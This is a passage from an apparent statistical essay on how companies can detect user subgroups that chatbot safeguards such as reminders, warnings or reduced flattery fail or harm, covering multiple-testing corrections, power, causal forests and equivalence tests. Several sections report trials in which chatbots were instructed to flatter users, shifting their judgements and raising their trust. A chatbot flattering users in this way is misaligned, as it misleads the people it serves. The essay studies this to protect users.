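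Doubling the second p-value to correct for two tests gives 0.042, so the finding remains statistically significant, though barely. The researchers balanced the two groups on both traits when they randomised, which suggests that they did not pick the traits after seeing the results. But they had three main outcomes and report these tests only for loneliness. If they had tested both traits on all three, the corrected p-value would be about 0.13. The result also depends on assumptions about the people who left, because 26% of the control group and 14% of the treatment group did not complete the final survey of the two-week period.

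Even if the difference is real, account age may not cause it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in their jobs or social lives.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a difference in the opposite direction, with frequent users apparently benefiting more from a chatbot's advice. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed it with a chatbot. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought participants with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Flattery would be expected to move them further apart, by pushing them further towards what they already wanted to do.

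This effect was larger among people who used AI tools at least once a week (p = 0.02). The researchers explain this with a model in which experienced users expect flattery and discount it, while inexperienced users take it at face value. They also tested whether the effect differed by use of AI for personal advice (p = 0.41) or for work (p = 0.16). Correcting for all three tests raises the p-value for weekly use to 0.06. The explanation is plausible, but this difference is weak evidence for it.

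The result also comes from comparing an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, so a company cannot use it to learn whether reducing flattery would help some users more than others.

### Making a chatbot less flattering

Conlon and Schwardmann tested a change in flattery by telling some of the chatbots to be more sycophantic. With these chatbots, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.03 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary version. Switching from the more flattering version to the ordinary one therefore had a clear average effect, as a safeguard might. They report differences by AI use only for the ordinary version, so the trial doesn't show who would gain most from the switch.

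The researchers also asked 249 experts to predict the results. About 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart, the opposite of what happened. Naming the right subgroup in advance makes a test far more powerful than searching for one. But since most of these experts got the direction of the average effect wrong, a company should not assume that its own experts will do better at guessing which small group is an exception.

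In an experiment on flattery by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in live conversations. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

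The flattering version agreed with users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the trial is a fair test of removing the flattery people get today, with one exception. The comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault, whereas a company trying to reduce flattery would probably aim for something between the two.

The researchers tested whether traits such as personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it changed these effects. After correction, none of the traits significantly changed the effect on people's views of the chatbot. Adjusting for the traits hardly changed the average effect on people's judgements about the conflict. The researchers concluded that anyone can be susceptible to flattery, not just vulnerable people.

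In a randomised trial, adjusting for users' traits should leave the average effect about the same, even if the effect varies a great deal between users. A stable average after adjustment is therefore not evidence that everyone responds in the same way.

The lack of significant differences is also weak evidence, because the trial could detect only large ones. Flattery raised people's willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.88, which implies a standard error of about 0.14. If a trait divides the participants into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice as large:

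2 × 0.14 = 0.28

This trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.79 points. That is larger than the average effect, even before correcting for testing many traits. For a group containing 5% of participants, the difference would have to be about 1.8 points. If flattery had no effect on such a group, this trial would probably miss it.

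### Warnings before a conversation

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a common economic misconception, such as the belief that every job taken by an immigrant is one less for a citizen. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some read that the chatbot's training data was slanted against their own political party. The strongest version of this message also described the political links of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

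Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, so the message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

The researchers checked whether the effect of the partisan messages varied with six traits: people's party, whether the misconception fitted their party's position, how strongly they supported the party, how hostile they were to the other side, how much they trusted AI, and how much they said they knew about the topic. They found no significant differences (p = 0.40 for party).

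Again, the trial could have missed a large difference between the parties. The strongest message raised final agreement with the misconception by 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.056. If the two parties had equal numbers of participants, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.11. If the true effects were 0.38 in one party and 0.07 in the other, a more than fivefold difference, the trial would fail to detect that difference about one time in five.

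Like a safety warning, this message told users something about the chatbot before the conversation began. But a safety warning is meant to protect people from a chatbot's mistakes, and in this trial the chatbot was arguing for the view with expert support. The message left people holding on to a misconception, so if the outcome is a measure of harm, the message increased it. The same message might have protected people from a chatbot that was trying to mislead them.

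The message also seems to have worked by starting a political argument. In the conversations, people who had seen the strongest version wrote more and argued back more. A reminder that a chatbot is not human, or that it can make mistakes, gives users no partisan reason to argue, so it might have a smaller effect and affect different people.

Another group in the trial saw a message closer to an ordinary warning. It said that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should not treat them as the final word on contested issues. The message had no detectable effect on average, with a confidence interval from about 12% more persuasion to 17% less.

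The published subgroup results cover only the two partisan messages. Searching for subgroups would have been at least as useful for the even-handed warning, because its average effect was close to zero and it could have made some people more careful and others more trusting.

### People missing from the trials

A search cannot find a group that the safeguard fails with if nobody from that group is in the trial, and several of these trials probably left out the people a company would most want to study. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and the users most attached to a chatbot probably refused. They also required at least 15 minutes of use a day, so their finding that the amount of daily use made no difference does not cover lighter users.

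Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. In the breakup trial by Menzel and colleagues, participants' relationships had ended almost 18 months earlier on average, so most were past the first weeks of grief. Both designs are reasonable, but they limit what the results show about people in a crisis.

A trial can also include too few users of a particular kind to analyse them separately. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. That leaves about 280 people who had, or about 31 in each of the nine combinations of mode and conversation. The reminder laws are aimed at companion chatbots, so even a trial of nearly a thousand people provides little evidence about the users those laws are meant to protect.

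### Causal forests in related trials

Lin and colleagues used causal forests to explore who was most open to persuasion by a chatbot. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they ran experiments in which a chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates. In both countries, when the chatbot used its standard approach, which candidate it argued for shifted people's preferences by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

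The researchers then ran a causal forest on 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, ranked the traits by how often the trees split on them, and plotted the estimated effect against each of the higher-ranked traits. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first, and the estimated effect was larger for people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age ranked first, and the estimated effect was smaller for older people.

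Some trait always comes first in such a ranking. The Canadian analysis was also small. It used only the 766 people who had talked to one version of the chatbot, and the researchers trained the forest on only some of them. They made the plots with held-out data, but each plot shows predictions for imaginary people with typical values of every trait except the one plotted. It doesn't test whether trusting and distrusting people in the held-out data responded differently.

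The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it suggests two specific hypotheses. They recorded both traits in both countries, so they could test trust in AI on the Polish data and age on the Canadian data, using one interaction test for each.

Other trials give little reason to expect attitudes to AI to matter everywhere. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in effect by trust in AI, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found none by attitudes to AI in any of eight analyses. But these trials tested different treatments from the Canadian trial, so their results do not contradict its result.

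Of the eight trials, Ashkinaze and colleagues' had the most careful search for differences in effect. Their tool, the As-If Machine, asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem affects them personally. They ran one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and one on cyberattacks on satellites, with 894. Each compared writing such a story with reading an expert-written story on the same issue, and with using the tool to write about something unrelated. The researchers measured how close the issue felt to people's own lives and what people thought about the policy.

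Before the experiments, the researchers registered their plan to use causal forests. They then summarised each forest with a best linear projection and corrected the results to control the false discovery rate. The comparison with the expert-written story used 13 traits, and the comparison with unrelated writing used 17, giving 120 coefficients across two outcomes and two experiments. Nine had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about six.

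Two of the nine remained significant after correction, and both involved how familiar people already were with an issue. The tool's effect on how close the issue felt, compared with unrelated writing, was smaller for people who knew more about it. The effect fell by 0.36 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in familiarity in the first experiment, and by 0.27 in the second. This may be because people who know an issue well already feel close to it, which leaves less room for change.

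The researchers corrected for multiple testing separately for each outcome in each comparison. Even if none of the traits mattered, eight independent corrections at the 5% level would have about a 34% chance of producing at least one false finding. After a Bonferroni correction for all 120 coefficients, the result from the first experiment (p = 0.000014) would remain significant, but the one from the second (p = 0.0012) would not. However, the researchers had predicted a difference by familiarity before either experiment and found it in both, which is much better evidence than one small p-value out of 120.

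The analysis has a flaw. Four of the 17 traits are things people did while using the tool, such as the length of their story and how often they accepted the AI's suggestions. Because these come after random assignment, including them could distort the other coefficients. The finding on familiarity does not seem to depend on including them. In a simpler comparison without them, the tool's effect on closeness in the first experiment was 1.09 standard deviations for people with low familiarity and 0.52 for everyone else.

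The second experiment also makes it possible to see what happens to differences that a search turns up. In the first experiment, six coefficients had p-values below 0.05 before correction:

| Trait | Outcome and comparison | First experiment | Second experiment | p-value in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Closeness, against unrelated writing | −0.36 | −0.27 | 0.001 |
| Age | Closeness, against unrelated writing | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.015 |
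| Tendency to personal distress | Closeness, against unrelated writing | −0.18 | +0.07 | 0.40 |
| Age | Attitudes, against unrelated writing | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Income | Closeness, against the expert story | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Vividness of mental imagery | Attitudes, against the expert story | +0.17 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Two of the six coefficients changed sign. The average of all six, measured in the direction of the original finding, fell from 0.21 to 0.08, as expected from the winner's curse. The experiments covered different issues and used different questions, so some of these differences in effect might exist for science funding but not for satellites.

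The result for age and closeness was not significant after correction for multiple testing in either experiment, but the coefficient was the same in both. If the researchers had treated the first experiment as a search and tested its six findings in the second, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have kept both familiarity and age, while Bonferroni's method would have kept only familiarity. An analyst who corrected each experiment separately and discarded every result that failed would have missed the difference by age.

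### A subgroup found after the fact

Menzel and colleagues' trial provides an example of a finding that passes a correction but still needs a second trial. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a chatbot conversation, usually about 20 minutes long, or surveys alone. The chatbot tried to identify painful beliefs about the breakup and help people reconsider them. A week later, distress had fallen 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the survey group, on a scale from 16 to 64.

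The researchers had registered several traits that might change the effect, and none of them was significant. They then looked at sex and age, and reported that the chatbot seemed to work better for men and for younger people. The table lists all nine p-values they give, with two corrections:

| Trait | Planned in advance? | p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
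| Sex | No | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Age | No | 0.044 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Distress at the start | Not stated | 0.101 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Anxious attachment | Yes | 0.165 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Length of relationship | Yes | 0.197 | 1 | 0.35 |
| In a new relationship | Yes | 0.352 | 1 | 0.53 |
| In contact with former partner | Yes | 0.606 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Avoidant attachment | Yes | 0.664 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Time since breakup | Yes | 0.807 | 1 | 0.81 |

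The finding on sex remains significant after both corrections, but the finding on age clearly does not. The number of reported tests is only a minimum, because the researchers also planned to test who had ended the relationship and gave no result. Counting that test would bring the total to ten. With a p-value of 0.003, the finding on sex stays significant under a Bonferroni correction for up to 16 tests.

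The researchers could easily have reached 17 tests. They also knew people's ethnicity and had recruited from two countries, so they had at least twelve traits to choose from, and they measured distress again after about a month. Testing twelve traits at both follow-ups would take 24 tests and raise the adjusted p-value to 0.07. There is no evidence that the researchers ran all 24, but they chose to look at sex after the planned tests had failed, so readers can't be sure how many tests to correct for.

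The finding is also based on few people. Among those who completed the one-week survey, 21 men had used the chatbot and 30 had not. Distress fell by 14.7 points in the men who used it and 3.3 points in those who didn't, an apparent benefit of 11.4 points. For women, the apparent benefit was 3.6 points (7.4 against 3.8). If these estimates are right, the chatbot still helps women, but less than it helps men.

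The men's improvement may be partly due to which of them completed the survey. Of the men for whom the researchers had data, 10 of the 31 in the chatbot group did not complete it, compared with 7 of the 37 in the control group. If those ten left because the conversation did not help them, the results from the other 21 overstate the chatbot's effect. If the ten had completed the survey and shown no improvement, the average fall in distress among men in the chatbot group would have been about 10 points instead of 14.7.

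The reported gap of 7.8 points between men and women is probably exaggerated too. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the true gap were 3 points, a trial of this size would find a significant gap only about one time in five, and the significant estimates would average about 6.6 points, more than twice the true gap.

Menzel and colleagues say that the result should be treated as a hypothesis. If the true gap is half the reported one, a new trial would need about 600 people at follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the same dropout rate, it would have to recruit about 900 people, more than three times as many as the original trial did.

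## Rare harms, small groups and when to act on an unconfirmed finding

A trial of 900 people could settle the question about the breakup chatbot because every participant has a distress score. But the harms companies worry about most are rare, so most people in a trial provide almost no information about them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, as ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

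### How many users a rare harm requires

Suppose a safeguard cuts the weekly rate of heightened attachment by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, a company needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 7.85 × 0.0027 / 0.0003² ≈ 235,000

users in each arm. About 353 of them would show signs of attachment without the safeguard and 282 with it, so the result depends on a difference of some 70 people among 470,000. When the rate of harm is 10%, the company can detect the same proportional cut with only 3,200 users per arm.

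Questions about a small group need far more:

| What the company wants to detect | Users per arm |
|---|---|
| A cut from 0.15% to 0.12% among all users | 235,000 |
| The same cut within a group that is 5% of users | 4.7 million |
| No effect in that group, and the cut for everyone else (interaction test) | 5.5 million |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups | 13 million |

Only the largest services could run the trials in the last three rows. Running a trial for longer helps less than expected, because many of the people who show signs of attachment one week will show them again the next.

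These figures also assume that the company measures the harm perfectly. OpenAI points out that a system for detecting rare events has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If a classifier catches 80% of the affected users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about 45% of the users it flags are false positives, and the figure in the first row of the table rises from 235,000 to about 567,000.

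### Commoner outcomes as proxies

A company can avoid needing such large samples by measuring a proxy, a more common outcome that stands in for the harm. If a safeguard improves scores on a loneliness questionnaire by 0.2 standard deviations, 390 people per arm are enough to detect it. Detecting the same improvement within a group that makes up 5% of users takes 7,800 people per arm.

A proxy can improve while the harm gets worse. Suppose 10% of a group use the chatbot for over three hours a day. These heavy users have a 1.05% risk of serious harm, the others have a 0.05% risk, and the group's overall rate is 0.15%. A reminder reduces the share of heavy users to 8%. If the risks stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to 0.13%. But if the reminder also distresses the remaining heavy users and raises their risk to 1.5%, the overall rate rises to about 0.17%. A company that measured only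 heavy use would see it fall by a fifth, and a causal forest trained on heavy use might rank this group among those the reminder helps most.

A safeguard can also change how much a classifier flags, as with the earlier warning that mentioned self-harm. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming*, a 2022 paper on randomised experiments, warns that this can produce a false finding even in a properly blinded trial. Such misclassification can also hide harm. For example, a model trained to steer away from talk about feelings would give a classifier less to flag, even if its users were just as attached to it as before.

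Checking some participants by hand can correct such errors, and *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) proposes a way to do this when those participants are not a representative sample. When the harm is rare, however, even a representative sample contains few of the cases a classifier missed. If a classifier misses a fifth of the users in the 0.15%, clinicians who interviewed 10,000 randomly chosen users would find about three of those it missed.

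### The argument for weaker evidence

Since the harm is serious and the tests are weak, a company might decide that strict correction for multiple testing is the wrong standard for safety. The argument runs:

1. Missing a group that the safeguard harms costs more than a false alarm.
2. Correcting for multiple tests makes the company more likely to miss such a group.
3. The company should therefore act on weaker evidence than a corrected test requires.

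The second premise is true. In World B, a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups reduces the chance of detecting the failing group from 84% to 29%.

The first premise depends on what the company does about a flag. In the trial of 40,000 users, 40 more people come to harm whether the company misses the group the safeguard fails or withdraws the safeguard from a group of the same size that was benefiting. The two errors are equally bad unless the company thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people hold that view, but the company would have to say how much worse it considers causing harm to be.

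The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for policymakers, who can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, and can leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Even if the first premise holds, the conclusion doesn't follow until the company knows how likely a flag is to be real. Let q be that probability, L the cost of missing a real failure and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the flag pays when

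q × L > (1 − q) × F, or L / F > (1 − q) / q

An uncorrected flag from a search of 101 groups is about 14% likely to be real, so acting on it is justified only if a missed failure does more than 0.86 / 0.14, or about six, times as much harm as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally harmful and the company withdraws the safeguard from 100 groups flagged this way, it spares about 14 × 40 = 560 people from harm and exposes about 86 × 40 = 3,440 to it.

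A flag is much more likely to be real when researchers had good reason to name the group in advance. If one in four such predictions is right, a flag from a single interaction test at the 5% level, with 84% power, is about 85% likely to be real. Acting on it is then worthwhile unless a false alarm does over five times as much harm as a missed failure. The case for accepting weaker evidence is therefore much stronger for a predicted group, such as isolated users who get reminders, than for one found by a forest.

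The argument is also right that nothing about safety singles out a 5% family-wise error rate. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, recommends Bonferroni's correction for decisions about product changes at Spotify, but says that the proper strictness depends on the two costs and on how often real effects occur. The company can work out its own threshold if it is willing to put numbers on these. Suppose one group in 101 fails, with the same difference in effect as in World B. The company should then flag a group when its interaction statistic z satisfies

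z > [2.94² / 2 + ln(100 × F / L)] / 2.94

where 2.94 is the average statistic for a failing group and 100 is the number of normal groups for each failing one.

| Cost of a missed failure | Threshold for z | Chance of detecting the failing group | False flags per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 3.04 | 46% | 0.1 |
| 10 times a false alarm | 2.25 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 1.47 | 93% | 7.1 |

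Bonferroni's threshold of 3.48 is too strict in every row, even when a missed failure and a false alarm are equally bad. But the usual uncorrected threshold of 1.96 is too lax unless a missed failure is at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm. These numbers depend heavily on the guess that one group in 101 fails, which nobody can check from a single trial.

Even a real difference may not justify withdrawing the safeguard. *Minimax regret and monotone optimality in multiple testing* (2026) compares treating nobody, only a subgroup, or everyone. It assigns each treatment a burden, which is the smallest benefit that makes the treatment worthwhile. If the treatment is worthwhile in the subgroup, treating everyone is best whenever the benefit to the others also exceeds their burden, even if they benefit much less than the subgroup. A reminder that works half as well for young people can therefore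 still be worth showing them.

### Between ignoring and withdrawing

A company with an unconfirmed flag has less drastic options than withdrawing the safeguard. The most informative is usually a follow-up trial that oversamples the flagged group. In World B, a trial of ordinary users would need about 36,000 people to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, because only 5% of users belong to the group. If the company recruits half the participants from the group, it needs about 6,400.

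Such a trial can change the decision. If it finds a significant difference in the same direction, the probability that the flag is real rises from 14% to about 84%. Otherwise, it falls to about 3%. Because of the winner's curse, the company should plan for a smaller difference than the search suggested. If the true difference is half as large, the trial needs roughly 25,000 people. With a harm rate of 0.15%, even a trial limited to the flagged group needs 470,000 members to detect a one-fifth reduction in harm. If the group is 5% of users, the service needs at least 9.4 million users to have that many members.

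The company could also test a modified safeguard in the flagged group, such as a spoken reminder for people who use voice. If it randomises members between no safeguard, the current version and the modified one, it can learn whether the current version fails and whether the new one works. This takes about 50% more people than a two-arm trial. Comparing only versions of the safeguard may be easier legally, because an operator covered by New York's reminder law can't withhold the reminders from isolated users but can compare wordings that all meet the requirements.

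Closer monitoring is the easiest option, but the company would learn little from it without a comparison group. If everyone gets the safeguard and the flagged group's rate of harm rises, a news event or a new model could be the cause. To rule this out, the company could keep withholding the safeguard from a random 10% of the group. It would need about 2.8 times as many members as with an even split for the same precision, but most of them would have the safeguard during the comparison.

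Monitoring also requires a system that detects harm. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute had testers explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's. The testers received no parental alerts, so a company that counted such alerts would have recorded no harm.

If a search has flagged several groups, the company may prefer a preregistered replication. It publishes the definition of each group, the outcome and the analysis, then repeats the whole trial on new users. This is less efficient than oversampling for testing any one group, but it tests all the groups and the average effect at once. *When AI Generates Covariates* (Fujita and Hattori, 2026) proposes labelling every claim about a trait before analysis, for example as "confirmatory", "exploratory" or "next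 trial". A group found by a causal forest would normally start as "exploratory" or "next trial".

### Showing that no group is seriously harmed

Sometimes the company wants to claim instead that its safeguard seriously harms no group. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, or to show that a safeguard does nothing in a group, so the company needs an equivalence test. *Testing for equivalence* (2018) explains that the null hypothesis in such a test is that the effect lies outside a range of unimportant values.

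Only the upper end of the range matters for a claim about harm, and statisticians call the one-sided version a non-inferiority test. The company might decide that a rise of 1 percentage point is the smallest serious harm. It would then test each group and declare the safeguard acceptable only if the tests rule out a rise that large in every group.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that this rule needs no correction to the significance level. If the safeguard seriously harms even one group, the company can accept it only if that group's test passes by mistake, which has at most a 5% chance. But the rule lowers power. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time.

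Suppose the company divides its 40,000 users in World A into 20 groups of 2,000, and the safeguard lowers harm by 2 points in every group. Each group has a 76% chance of passing, so all 20 pass in only about 0.4% of trials. With 160,000 users, all 20 pass in about 98% of trials. The claim is much easier to support when the safeguard is effective, because its true effect is further from the margin.

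The rule is different if the company stops a rollout whenever any group looks harmed. Each extra group adds another chance of stopping by mistake, and Schultzberg says decisions to stop a rollout do need a correction across all the tests.

A non-inferiority test covers only the groups on the company's list. No trial can extend it to every possible group, because the estimated effect for a group of 20 people has a standard error of about 13 points. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) offers tests for whether any kind of user has an effect above a chosen margin. These tests can show that the safeguard harms some group, but they can't rule out harm to every group. The paper's tests for a mixture of benefit and harm also have no guaranteed power when both are weak.

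A company could instead claim that the safeguard works about equally well for two groups. For outcomes measured as the time until an event, *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) tests whether the effects in two complementary subgroups differ by less than a margin set in advance. A treatment that passes could still harm both groups equally.

### A limit on individual harm

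A company could also skip the naming of groups and directly limit how many people its rule for assigning the safeguard harms. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, do this with conformal methods, which compare each new case with past cases and don't rely on a model being correct. When the outcome counts harm, their guarantee is

P(the user gets the treatment, Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0) ≤ α

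In words, the chance that the rule treats a new user who comes to harm because of the treatment is at most α. For an evenly randomised trial, the method works as follows:

1. Train models on part of the trial to predict outcomes with and without the treatment, and rank users by predicted benefit relative to possible harm.
2. Set other participants aside for calibration. Count as "possibly harmed" anyone who had a bad outcome with the treatment, or a good outcome without it (since the treatment might have spoiled it). For each kind of user, keep only participants from the arm that the models predict will give the lower count.
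3. For a new user, count the possibly harmed participants who rank at least as well, add one, and divide by the number of calibration participants plus one.
4. Treat the user if the result is at most α and the models predict a benefit.

With 999 calibration participants and a limit of 2.5%, the rule is to treat people in ranked order until the ranking has passed 24 possibly harmed participants. If the models are poor, the ranking will be poor and fewer people will benefit, but the guarantee still holds.

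Jin and Egami tested the method on data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. They counted a person as harmed if that person's belief would have scored below 50 after a neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. They set a limit of 2.5% and tested the rules on 667 people.

| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm | Belief below 50 afterwards |
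|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Method, aiming for the best outcomes | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |
| Method, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.07% | 25.0% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The method kept most of the benefit while treating over 90% of people. But the harm figures are noisy estimates of upper bounds. The 3.92% figure has a standard error of 1.11 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that treating everyone would have exceeded the limit.

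The guarantee assumes that the outcome is yes or no, that one person's treatment doesn't affect others, that the company knows the assignment probabilities, and that new users come from the same population as the trial. Jin and Egami describe a way to reweight the data if the mix of users changes. Reweighting would not help if a new model changed how the same kinds of users respond.

The limit is also an average over all users. A rule could meet a 2.5% limit while harming half the members of a group that makes up 5% of users, as long as it harmed nobody else. The company can apply the limit within a group by calibrating on that group's members alone, but it must name the group and have at least 39 calibration participants from it before the rule can treat anyone.

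The method works poorly for a safeguard against a rare harm, because it has to count every harm that occurs with the safeguard as one the safeguard may have caused. In World A, 8% of users are harmed with the safeguard, so a limit of 2.5% allows the company to give it to only about 31% of users. The safeguard lowers the rate of harm for every kind of user, so withholding it from the other 27,500 would lead to about 550 more people being harmed.

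### Traits the company doesn't know

All these methods assume that the company has recorded the traits that matter, but it may not know which users are mentally ill or under 18. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots behaved most worryingly with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and significantly less so with simulated healthy users. These results suggest that a diagnosis could matter more than the account age or hours of use that a company normally records, but they don't measure harm to real people, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

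Companies sometimes estimate the missing trait. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, times of use and the age of the account. This estimate can determine which safeguards the user gets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

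Wrong guesses make a failing group harder to find by mixing its members with everyone else. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system flags 88% of them but also 5% of adults. Only about two thirds of the flagged users are then minors. If the safeguard's effect differs by 4.2 points between minors and adults, it differs by only 2.7 points between flagged and unflagged users, and the company needs nearly twice as many people to detect the difference. *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data* (2017) develops a correction for a similar problem in medicine, but a company could correct for wrong guesses only if it knew how common they were.

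The system's guesses about which users are minors can also change during a trial. A safeguard that leads people to talk about different topics may change which of them the system takes for minors. This would cause the same problem as grouping users by their hours of use during the trial. Fujita and Hattori propose that the company compute the trait from data recorded before assignment, using a fixed version of the model.

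Collecting better data on users' mental health would intrude on their privacy. A company that infers mental illness from conversations creates sensitive records about people who never agreed to it, and many of those records will be wrong. It could instead ask volunteers about their mental health before the trial and use their answers only for research. The people at highest risk may be the least likely to volunteer, so the company should not assume the results apply to them.

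Even a confirmed finding would be hard to act on, because the company would have to identify the affected users each time it applied the safeguard. If a reminder distresses people with psychosis, the company could give everyone a gentler one instead of guessing who is ill, but it would first need to check that the gentler reminder still works for everyone else.
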